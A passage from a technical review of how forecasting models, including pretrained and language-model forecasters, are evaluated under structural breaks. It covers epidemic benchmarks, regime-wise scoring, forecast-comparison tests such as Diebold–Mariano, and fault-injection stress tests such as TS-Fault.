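| Training data for a new network | Latest 100 observations | About 6,500 other outbreaks | Earlier part of the same dataset |
| Pretrained models | None | None | Chronos-2 and TimesFM |
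| Last-value forecast | Better than nearly all models | Not tested | Worst |
| Best methods | Last value | Networks overall, exponential smoothing before the peak | Pretrained models |

With 100 daily observations, a 12-day lookback and a 28-day horizon, there are at most 61 training windows, and a fifth of the data goes to validation. A large network can learn little from so few windows, even when each covers many regions. In the IDOBE benchmark, by contrast, networks could learn the usual shape of a wave from thousands of other waves, and pretrained models had already been trained on data from outside the dataset. The networks that Panja and colleagues trained from scratch, such as LSTM and Transformers, did only moderately well and were erratic, which is consistent with a shortage of training data.

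It can't be the whole explanation, because DLinear did worse than the last-value forecast in most of Lyu and colleagues' forecasts but had a lower median error than it in Panja and colleagues' test. Panja and colleagues gave DLinear 24 past values instead of 12 and, usually, a longer history. They may also have tested it on easier periods. They describe the test as both "fixed-origin" and "rolling-window". With a fixed origin, each dataset would have only one test period per horizon, probably at the end of the record, and several of the COVID-19 series end in 2023 or 2024, after the largest waves. Lyu and colleagues tested throughout the record, including those waves.

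Leakage may also have helped the winners. Adiga and colleagues shuffled the outbreaks and put 60% in the training set, 20% in validation and 20% in the test set, so one state's Omicron wave could be in training while a neighbouring state's was in the test set. A state's case and hospitalisation records for the same wave also count as separate outbreaks, and the weeks added at each end make successive outbreaks overlap. The classical models were fitted only to the outbreak they were forecasting, sometimes to just eight weeks of it, which makes exponential smoothing's lead before the peak more impressive.

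Contamination could similarly favour the pretrained models in EpiCastBench. All 40 datasets are public and 36 of them end before 2024, so Chronos-2 or TimesFM may have trained on some of them or on related series from the same waves. This problem doesn't affect the 2025/26 season, in which Google's AI-written models matched or beat the CDC ensembles, because those forecasts were made in real time.

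None of the three benchmarks supports the claim that deep models anticipate outbreaks. Lyu and colleagues found that every method underpredicted outbreaks, and the networks' advantage in IDOBE came mainly after the peak. The typical outbreak in that collection rises steeply and declines slowly, so the decline gives a model more weeks of data and is easier to predict.

### Recovering after a new variant

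Forecasters who can't foresee a break can still try to recover from it quickly. In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly forecasts recovered, using COVID-19 hospitalisations in the 50 US states from June 2021 to December 2022. This period covers Delta and four Omicron variants (BA.1, BA.2, BA.5 and BQ.1). Each week, a large language model classified the coming trend in each state into one of five classes, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase.

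EpiEvolve uses a language model that Lu and colleagues trained on data up to May 2021 and then left unchanged. It adapts through a written memory:

1. Each week, the system looks up similar past forecasts and their outcomes, giving more weight to those from the current variant period.
2. The language model reads these cases, along with general rules from earlier mistakes, and forecasts all 50 states.
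3. When the outcomes arrive, it writes a one-sentence lesson about each forecast.
4. Every four weeks, or when a new variant becomes dominant or errors jump, it turns repeated lessons into rules.

In June 2022, for instance, Florida's hospitalisations had been mostly stable, and the unaided model forecast no change. The memory contained a case from Georgia, where admissions had begun to rise with BA.5, and a rule that an emerging variant often ends a stable period. Given this case and rule, the model correctly forecast a moderate increase.

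The table gives the share of correct forecasts and the average recovery lag after the four changes of variant.

| Method | BA.2 | BA.5 | BQ.1 | Whole period | Recovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, unchanged | 0.642 | 0.431 | 0.456 | 0.561 | 5 weeks |
| Language model, regularly retrained | 0.625 | 0.460 | 0.490 | 0.566 | 5 weeks |
| EpiEvolve | **0.687** | **0.563** | **0.582** | **0.629** | **2 weeks** |
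| Hub ensemble | 0.469 | 0.139 | 0.165 | 0.325 | Not defined |

Lu and colleagues define the lag as the number of weeks until a method's weekly accuracy first reaches its average accuracy from the fourth week of a variant period to the end of that period. Each method is therefore compared with its own later accuracy, so an inaccurate method can have a short lag. Suppose one method averages 0.45 from the fourth week on and scores 0.40 and 0.47 in the first two weeks, while another averages 0.60 and scores 0.52, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.61 in the first four. The first has a lag of two weeks and the second a lag of four, although the second was more accurate in both of the first two weeks. One lucky week can also end the lag early, and four variant changes are a small sample to average over.

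EpiEvolve had both the shortest lag and the highest accuracy, so its advantage doesn't depend on this quirk. Its accuracy gain of 0.068 over the unchanged model amounts to about 275 more correct forecasts out of 4,050. But Lu and colleagues don't report a simple baseline, such as repeating the last known trend.

The comparison with the hub ensemble is much less convincing. The ensemble was right 14% of the time for BA.5, below the 20% expected from a random choice among five classes. But its teams forecast numbers of admissions, not classes. Lu and colleagues sorted the 23 points of each forecast range into the five classes and chose the class with the most points. The outer classes have no limit, so a wide range centred on no change can be classed as a substantial increase or decrease. The low score may come more from this conversion than from the forecasts.

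Indirect leakage is another concern, because the language model, Qwen3, came out in 2025 and its general training text probably included accounts of the BA.5 wave. All the versions built on Qwen3 share this advantage, so it doesn't explain EpiEvolve's lead over the unchanged model, but it could make all of their accuracies too high. Only a test on later variants could show whether it does.

### Marking the date of a policy change

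Forecasters sometimes know in advance when a break will happen. A government usually announces a new health policy before it takes effect, even if nobody knows how large the effect will be. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, tested whether a pretrained model forecasts better when its input marks the date of the change.

They first trained small Transformers on artificial data in which one linear rule replaced another partway through a sequence. A model given the date of the switch in advance stopped relying on the old rule when the switch came. Models without the date kept applying the old rule, and their errors rose to almost ten times the usual level. A model given the date one step after the switch caught up immediately, while models that had to infer the change from the data needed several more observations.

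Dudley and colleagues then used disease records from Thailand for 1980 to 2021, from which they cut 30-step episodes around known policy changes. To forecast a target episode, they gave a pretrained model the other episodes as examples, along with the target's values so far, and had it predict the next three. The inputs also included whether the policy was expected to raise or lower the number of cases. In one version they added the distance in time to the policy change, either as a plain number or as a set of waves.

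Marking the date of the change cut the mean absolute error by about 25% at the forecast origins just before it, where the three-step forecast crosses into the new regime. The advantage shrank once the recent data included the new regime. All versions were given the expected direction of the effect, so the gain comes from the timing alone. This makes the test fairer to the unmarked version, but a real forecaster may be less sure of the direction.

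The test is not fully chronological, because an episode from the 1980s could be paired with examples from decades later. A forecaster at the time could not have used those examples. They are less revealing than future values of the same series, though, because they show how diseases responded to other policies.

The method is similar to the French electricity model that made one large adjustment on the announced date of the lockdown. It needs a known date for the change, as with a school closure or a vaccination campaign. Laboratories may not identify a new variant until cases are already rising.

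## How to test a forecaster under structural change

A live test can run for years without a structural break, so researchers usually have to find breaks in past data or create them artificially. Real breaks are few, and artificial ones may not resemble them. The simplest methods below need only past data with one break whose date is known. Later methods need several breaks, a long record after a break, or assumptions about what a break looks like.

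### Retraining as the origin moves

In rolling-origin evaluation, a researcher can plot a model's error against the time since the break. If they train the model once and move only the forecast origin, the curve shows how a frozen model's error changes over time. If they retrain it at each origin, the curve shows how the whole training and forecasting procedure performs, including how quickly it stops relying on the old regime.

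The table gives the approximate squared error one day ahead under four training schemes for the earlier series, whose dependence on yesterday's value, $\phi$, drops from 0.9 to 0.3. The shocks have variance 1, and 100 days of data precede the break. Even a forecaster who knew the new $\phi$ would have an average squared error of 1.

| Training data | 20 days after the break | 100 days after the break |
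|---|---|---|
| The 100 days before the break, never updated | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| All data so far | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| Latest 50 days | 1.30 | 1.02 |
| Latest 20 days | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The 20-day window recovers fastest but always loses about 5% in accuracy, because it estimates $\phi$ from so little data. This model has only one coefficient to learn, but a deep network can't learn from 20 days of data, so its developers need to test several window lengths and retraining intervals. A pretrained forecaster that is never retrained can adapt only through its lookback window.

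When methods update a model during the test, their scores are comparable only if they all use newly arrived outcomes on the same timetable. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that published methods differ in this timing. For example, TAFAS learns from forecasts whose outcomes have only partly arrived, as well as from complete ones.

A fair test of an updating method includes a well-trained model that never updates, because the method can look good by repairing a badly trained model. *Training on the Future* (2026) audited four updating methods on PatchTST and five families of datasets. How PatchTST was originally trained changed the error by up to a factor of 25, more than any updating method did. The four methods beat simple corrections calculated from a formula in only one case.

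### Scoring each regime separately

To score regimes separately, a researcher first dates them using information unrelated to the models' errors, such as a lockdown order or the week a variant became dominant. The researcher then groups the windows around each date by whether their inputs and targets come from the old regime, the new one or both. With hourly data, a 96-hour lookback and a 24-hour horizon, 23 windows have targets on both sides of the break. The next 96 have targets entirely in the new regime, but their inputs still include old data. In later windows, the inputs and targets all come from the new regime.

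Errors in the 23 straddling windows mostly reflect the size of the change, because no model can foresee an unannounced break. Errors in the next 96 windows show how quickly the model adapts. Averaging all the windows after the break would hide a slow recovery if the new regime lasts for months.

For each group of windows, a report should give the model's error, a naive baseline's error on the same windows, and the number of separate breaks that those errors come from. It needs both errors because a model can improve relative to the baseline while its forecasts get worse.

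Sometimes nobody recorded when a break happened. A researcher can then estimate its date by trying every possible split of the series and choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from the two segment means:

$$\hat T_1=\arg\min_{T_1}\left[\sum_{t\le T_1}(y_t-\bar y_1)^2+\sum_{t>T_1}(y_t-\bar y_2)^2\right].$$

For the counts 20, 22, 21, 30, 31 and 29, splitting after the third value gives a sum of squared deviations from the segment means of 4. Splitting after the second gives 64.75, so the estimated break comes after the third.

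Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, review methods for estimating when a break occurred. They explain that a longer record does not make the estimated date more exact, because only the observations near the break help locate it. Adding series can help a great deal, but only if they all break at the same time, which neighbouring states in an epidemic often do not. The estimates are suitable for sorting past errors into regimes, but they use data from after the break, so no forecaster could have had them at the time.

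### How often breaks must happen to change the ranking

Suppose a researcher has measured the errors of two models by regime. Model A averages 1.0 in calm weeks and 5.0 at breaks, and model B averages 1.3 and 2.5.

| Share of weeks with breaks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | **1.00** | 1.30 |
| 10% | **1.40** | 1.42 |
| 20% | 1.80 | **1.54** |

If a share $p$ of weeks are break weeks, A's average error is $1.0(1-p)+5.0p=1+4p$ and B's is $1.3(1-p)+2.5p=1.3+1.2p$. The two are equal when

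$$1+4p=1.3+1.2p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{0.3}{2.8}\approx10.7\%.$$

In general, the switching point is B's disadvantage in calm weeks divided by the sum of that disadvantage and its advantage at breaks, which here is $0.3/(0.3+2.5)$.

A benchmark's share of break weeks depends largely on which dates it happens to cover. In a test year of 52 weeks, A scores better if five are break weeks (9.6%), and B scores better if six are (11.5%). Reporting the errors for each regime separately lets readers weight them by their own estimate of $p$, the share of break weeks, which a single average does not allow.

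Readers can also weight errors by the harm they do. If an error at a break does three times as much harm as the same error in a calm week, the switching point falls to $0.3/(0.3+7.5)$, or 3.8%.

Using A in calm weeks and B at breaks would be better still, with an average error of 1.15 if breaks occur in 10% of weeks. A real system would recognise some breaks late and raise some false alarms. If it used the wrong model in a quarter of break weeks and a fifth of calm weeks, its average error would be 1.27, still lower than either model's alone.

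### Holding out a whole regime

Scoring by regime shows how a model performed on a break, but the training data may already include a similar one. To test a model on an unfamiliar regime, a researcher removes the whole regime from the training data. For epidemics, this can mean leaving out a wave or an entire disease.

1. Choose one wave as the test set.
2. Remove every record of that wave from the training data, including other states and related measures such as deaths and hospital admissions.
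3. Choose the model's settings on a different held-out wave.
4. Train on the remaining waves and score the forecasts on the test wave.
5. Repeat with each wave as the test set, and give every wave equal weight in the average.

The second step would have prevented the possible leak between neighbouring states in the IDOBE benchmark. The third step matters because settings tuned on calm data tend to suit calm data.

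If each wave is held out in turn, some models train on waves that came after the test wave. These tests measure whether a model can handle an unfamiliar regime, but nobody could have made those forecasts at the time. Training only on earlier waves solves this but leaves very little training data for the first few tests, so five waves give two or three usable tests.

A model may also do worse on a held-out regime because that regime is harder to forecast. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, a researcher can train a second model on the same amount of data, including earlier examples of the regime, and test both models on the same period. In the traffic study, which used this test, Graph WaveNet's weekend error was about half as large when the training data included weekends.

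A test that holds out a disease also needs a date limit on the training data. A model trained on COVID-19 data from 2020 may learn about the restrictions that also suppressed influenza that winter, even if it was never trained on influenza data. With a pretrained forecaster, the researcher usually can't remove training data and must rely on the developers' account of what the model was trained on.

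The strength of the evidence depends on the number of held-out regimes, not the number of forecasts. If model A beats model B on all five held-out epidemic waves, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of $2\times0.5^5\approx0.06$. A sixth win would lower it to 0.03, but many epidemic series do not contain six comparable waves.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists have developed tests for deciding whether one forecaster is really better than another, or whether a forecaster has become worse. The most widely used is the Diebold–Mariano test of 1995. For each of $n$ test periods, the researcher takes the difference between the two models' losses, $d_t=L_{A,t}-L_{B,t}$, where the loss is usually the squared error. The statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

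$$\mathrm{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat J/n}},\qquad \hat J=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{q}\left(1-\frac{k}{q+1}\right)\hat\gamma_k.$$

Here $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ periods apart, and $\hat\gamma_0$ is their variance. The Newey–West weights in $\hat J$ allow for correlation between neighbouring periods. A test statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) uses this test with Newey–West adjustments to compare forecasting methods on financial markets.

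The test assumes that the average difference and its correlations stay the same throughout the test period. If model A is better before a break and model B is better after it, their advantages can cancel out, and the test may show no difference between models that behave very differently.

Small samples cause a second problem. Twelve weekly forecasts made four weeks ahead share most of their targets, and a standard correction for this multiplies the test statistic by 0.71. The threshold also rises to 2.20, so the uncorrected statistic has to exceed 3.1. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) planned to use the Diebold–Mariano test on real monthly series when comparing pretrained and classical models in *Foundation or Formula*, but dropped it because three forecast origins per series gave it no power.

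### Tests for a forecast breakdown

Giacomini and Rossi (2009) designed a test for one model whose forecasts may have become worse. It compares the model's later losses with its average loss on the training data, $\bar L_{\mathrm{in}}$. *Theory of Evolutionary Spectra for Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Inference* (2021) gives the statistic as

$$SL_t=L_t-\bar L_{\mathrm{in}},\qquad t_{\mathrm{GR}}=\frac{\sqrt n\,\overline{SL}}{\sqrt{\hat J_{SL}}}.$$

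The surprise loss $SL_t$ is the amount by which the loss at time $t$ exceeds the training loss, and $\hat J_{SL}$ is its variance, adjusted for correlation as above. In a one-sided test, a test statistic above 1.645 is evidence of a breakdown at the 5% level.

A fitted model nearly always does better on its training data than on new data, so comparing its training loss with its later loss can suggest a break where there is none. For a linear regression with 10 coefficients and 100 observations, the expected squared error is about 0.9 times the noise variance on the training data and 1.1 times on new data, a rise of 22% without any break. Giacomini and Rossi's test has a version that corrects for this, but a small correction would not be enough for a large network, which can fit its training data almost perfectly. For a deep model, it is safer to compare later loss with the loss on a validation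 period that was not used for training or tuning.

### The fluctuation test

Giacomini and Rossi (2010) also proposed a test that tracks two models' relative accuracy over time. It computes a Diebold–Mariano-type statistic on a moving window of $m$ periods:

$$F_t=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt m}\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t}d_j,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the long-run variance $\hat J$ estimated from the whole test period. The researcher compares the largest absolute value of $F_t$ with a threshold. The threshold is higher than 1.96 because the largest of many values will often be large by luck. It is about 3.2 when the window covers a fifth of the test period and 3.4 when it covers a tenth.

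A plot of $F_t$ can show when one model overtook the other, but the researcher must choose the window length in advance. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) implements the test and notes that it fixes both the window length and the forecast horizon. The paper's own method searches over unknown intervals and several horizons together.

### When one break is all the evidence

The example of models A and B shows how these tests perform after a short break. Suppose the break covers the last ten of 100 test weeks. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model's loss is constant within a regime, and A's training loss is 1.0. A's loss minus B's is −0.3 in the first 90 weeks and 2.5 in the last ten.

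| Test | Ignoring autocorrelation | Newey–West with four lags | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano, A against B | −0.24 | −0.12 | ±1.96 |
| Breakdown, model A | 3.33 | 1.63 | 1.645 |
| Fluctuation, A against B, 20-week window | 5.86 | 2.86 | ±3.18 |

None of the tests is significant with the usual Newey–West correction for autocorrelation, although A's loss was five times higher during the break. The correction treats ten bad weeks in a row as strong correlation in the noise, which inflates the standard error. The breakdown statistic would still be 1.63 if A's loss had risen to 50 instead of 5, because its numerator and denominator grow together. Casini and Perron describe tests for a change in the mean whose power can even fall toward zero as the change gets larger.

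A ten-week window would raise the fluctuation statistic to 4.6, above its threshold of 3.4, because it exactly matches the length of the break. But choosing that window after looking at the errors would be another form of data snooping. Ignoring autocorrelation wouldn't help either, because ten consecutive bad weeks are one event.

Simulations used to study these tests often have more data after the break than forecasters can expect. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) includes series of 200 and 300 observations with a break 70% or 80% of the way through, leaving at least 40 observations after it. A new epidemic wave might provide 12 weekly observations. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) treats such short episodes as a separate problem. With one short episode, a researcher can report the size of the errors but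 has little basis to claim that one model handles breaks better in general.

### Stress tests with injected faults

Researchers can create as many artificial breaks as they want. Zhao and colleagues call for stress tests based on realistic scenarios and define each test case by the altered input, the target, the rule that altered the data, the rule's settings and a difficulty score. For a hospital, the rule might raise admissions gradually and delete some daily reports. Its settings would be the size and duration of the rise and the number of deleted reports. Researchers can vary each setting to find out which one makes the forecasts fail.

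One approach is to divide failures into local events and lasting regime changes, each affecting either one series or the relationships between several. The test then covers all four kinds at several levels of difficulty, with separate results for each kind.

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 models on six datasets, four of them versions of ETT. Each model forecasts 96 steps from 336 steps of history, once with the original history and once with a faulty version. The researchers place each fault where it should do the most harm, such as near a change in the series or in a stretch that strongly affects a reference model's forecast.

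The table gives the median rise in error for each kind of fault and the rank correlation between the models' rankings on clean and faulty data.

| Injected fault | Median rise in MSE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spike or brief shift with distorted timing | 3.7% | 0.93 |
| Related series respond to one shock with the wrong timing or sign | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| New trend, cycle and volatility, with missing data around the switch | About 18,000% | 0.03 |
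| Faulty sensor that distorts other series and causes gaps in them | About 1,400% | 0.06 |

Accuracy on clean data predicted performance well under brief faults but hardly at all under the other two kinds, which accounted for all 884 cases in which a model's error rose at least tenfold.

### What the robustness ratio rewards

TS-Fault's main measure of robustness is the ratio of faulted to clean error:

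$$r=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{faulted}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{clean}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the faults did not raise the error. The table shows nine of the 21 models. Its last column gives each model's rank among all 21 by median percentage rise in error, where rank 1 is the smallest rise.

| Model | Clean MSE | Faulted MSE | Average ratio | Robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | **0.449** | 21.6 | 54.6 | 7 |
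| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555.2 | 18 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272.3 | 21 |
| DLinear | 0.562 | 66.9 | 197.3 | 20 |
| GRU | 0.680 | **0.775** | 1.14 | 3 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | **1.07** | 2 |
| TCN | 0.874 | 7.39 | 7.90 | **1** |
| FEDformer | 1.072 | 24.3 | 22.6 | 5 |
| Naive | 1.238 | 129.5 | 105.7 | 4 |

Measuring robustness by the ratio between a model's errors on clean and faulty data can make a model with a high clean error look better than it is. N-BEATS, a feedforward network, had a much lower error than the naive forecast on both clean and faulty data, but it ranks below the naive forecast on robustness. A forecast that always gave the training mean would have a perfect ratio of 1, regardless of the input. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using N-BEATS and FEDformer as their example, and also report the absolute rise in error.

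One of their main findings is a correlation of −0.54 between the models' ranks on clean accuracy and on robustness, from which they conclude that the most accurate models tend to be the most fragile. But they rank robustness by the percentage rise in error, which divides by the clean error and so penalises accurate models. Ranking the 21 models by average faulted error instead gives a correlation of about 0.05. On that measure, clean accuracy barely predicts accuracy under these faults, which is a weaker conclusion but still a useful warning.

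The GRU and the LSTM, two recurrent networks, also did well on faulted error, so their success isn't only a result of how the ratio is calculated. One likely reason is that the values these networks pass to their output layer always lie between −1 and 1, which prevents an extreme input from producing an extreme forecast. Models with instance normalization, such as PatchTST and iTransformer, rescale their forecasts to match the faulty window, so the distortion carries over into the forecasts.

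TS-Fault always scores forecasts against the original, undisturbed future, so a model that follows a change in the input scores worse. After a real structural break, the future follows the new regime, and a model that ignored the change would be wrong. TS-Fault is therefore a good test of resistance to bad data, such as readings from a broken sensor, but it doesn't measure how well a model adapts to a lasting change. The pretrained models may have done poorly partly because they readily follow recent data, which would help them after a real break.

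Because the target is unchanged, a model that had memorised the original series could still predict the true future despite an injected fault. This weakens the advantage Zhao and colleagues claim for injected faults, that a model can't have memorised a faulty window that did not exist during training. Even so, the three pretrained models had the highest errors of all under injected faults.

### A benchmark for updating methods

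In *Shift-Aware Test Time Adaptation and Benchmarking for Time-Series Forecasting*, Grover and Etemad introduced TTFBench, a different kind of constructed test designed for methods that update a model during the test. It has thousands of series with shifts of varying type and strength.

A model scores well on TS-Fault by ignoring a change in its input. TTFBench is meant to measure how well a method adapts to such a change, so its purpose is closer to that of a test on a structural break.

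Grover and Etemad built TTFBench alongside their own updating method, DynaTTA, which improved forecasts in their tests. Developers who design both a method and its test may choose shifts that suit the method, even without intending to. In the audit of updating methods, only DynaTTA beat the simple formula-based corrections, and only on one dataset, ETTm1. The audit used ordinary benchmark data, so it does not contradict the TTFBench results, but an independent test on other shifts would make those results more convincing.

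### Simulated series with a known process

A researcher can also generate entire series from equations, and so know the true process and the lowest error that any forecaster could achieve, such as the 1.0 in the example of the retrained model. With real data, researchers never know that limit, which makes it hard to tell a poor model from an unpredictable period.

Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 series from nine processes to compare TimesFM 3.0 with classical methods. In one process, the level jumps by ten noise standard deviations 70% of the way through the history. They put the jump in the history because no method can predict an unannounced jump in the forecast period. The model has between 7 and 60 observations after the jump and must forecast the next 12 steps.

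TimesFM 3.0 was slightly more accurate than the classical methods on these breaks. Its 80% intervals were also better, containing 83% to 89% of outcomes. The classical methods' intervals were about twice as wide and contained 97% to almost 100%, because the jump raised those methods' estimates of ordinary variability.

One measure of robustness divides a model's error by the error of the best method on the same kind of series. Unlike with the ratio in TS-Fault, a model can't look robust on this measure by being inaccurate everywhere. Across 36 combinations of process and series length, TimesFM 3.0's worst ratio was 1.31, compared with 2.22 for automatic ARIMA, the best classical method on this measure. Four other pretrained models had worst ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, so pretrained models in general did not share TimesFM 3.0's robustness.

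This ratio depends on which methods are in the comparison. In a version with randomly drawn parameters, the lowest worst ratio among the classical methods fell from 2.12 to 1.58 when they had to detect seasonality themselves. The ratio fell because the seasonal naive forecast, which automatic ARIMA was compared with, became much less accurate without knowing the length of the season. ARIMA itself had not improved in its worst case.

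TimesFM 3.0 also lost its advantage at longer horizons. One process grows and then levels off near 200. When growth had stopped before the forecast began, the model forecast a decline to 128 by step 48. Automatic ARIMA and the seasonal naive forecast were far more accurate. Such forecasts could mislead a planner after an epidemic or sales of a new product have leveled off.

A model cannot have memorised the values of newly simulated series, but it may have trained on similar series. Google trained TimesFM 3.0 partly on synthetic series, which included level shifts. At the same level of difficulty, the model's advantage over automatic ARIMA was 4% to 6% larger on the processes that suit no classical method, including the one with breaks. Ebrahim and colleagues note that this could be because the model was familiar with such series or because the classical methods fit them poorly.

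### Whether artificial breaks resemble real ones

The most serious objection to constructed tests is that a model's performance on them may not carry over to real events. Zhao and colleagues reply that a test is realistic if it has the right structure, even if the event never happened. They add that real failures are too rare to test models thoroughly, and that developers of self-driving cars routinely use constructed scenarios. This is a good argument for constructing scenarios, but the researcher still has to choose their size. Zhao and colleagues list calibrating difficulty to documented failures as an open problem.

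The size of the faults in TS-Fault shows why calibration matters. The naive forecast repeats the last input value, so its error measures how far a fault moved the end of the input from the true future. Its MSE averaged 129.5 over all four kinds of fault. Nearly all of that came from the two severe kinds, so they averaged about 258. If the data are standardised in the usual way, this is an error of about 16 training standard deviations. Even at the mildest of the five levels, the error would be about five standard deviations. A simple check for implausible values would catch many such inputs before they reached a forecaster. By comparison, the French lockdown more than tripled the additive model's percentage error even though the data were correct.

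Ebrahim and colleagues tested whether their simulation results carried over to real data. For 1,000 real monthly series, they used the most similar simulated series to predict how TimesFM 3.0 would compare with automatic ARIMA. The correlation between the predictions and the actual results was 0.06 (95% interval about 0 to 0.13). They therefore could not use the results from their nine simulated processes to choose a model for a particular real series.

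TimesFM 3.0 was also tested on 101 economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after its documented training data. It had a higher average error than automatic ARIMA (MASE of 0.607 versus 0.540), but the difference was not statistically significant. A few series raised its average because it extended recent movements, including the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, much too far. In the simulation, the new level was permanent, so following it was right, but a real change may stop or reverse soon after the forecast.

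A researcher can check a test that uses an artificial break by matching the break's size, speed and duration to those of a documented one, such as a lockdown. If the models rank in the same order on both, the artificial break is more credible as a test of similar events. Agreement on one event is still weak evidence that artificial breaks are good tests for other kinds of change.

### Tuning models to a published test

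Developers can also tune their models to the faults in a published test. Zhao and colleagues propose publishing the rules but withholding some combinations of settings. For example, a rule with four settings at five levels each has 625 combinations, so the organisers could publish 500 and keep 125 for the final test. They also argue that keeping a test secret makes tuning harder to notice but does not prevent it.

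Withholding combinations stops developers from fitting the exact test cases, but a model trained on 500 versions of a fault will probably handle the other 125 well. It may still fail on a kind of fault the rules do not include. A stricter test would withhold an entire kind of fault, as one might withhold a whole epidemic wave.
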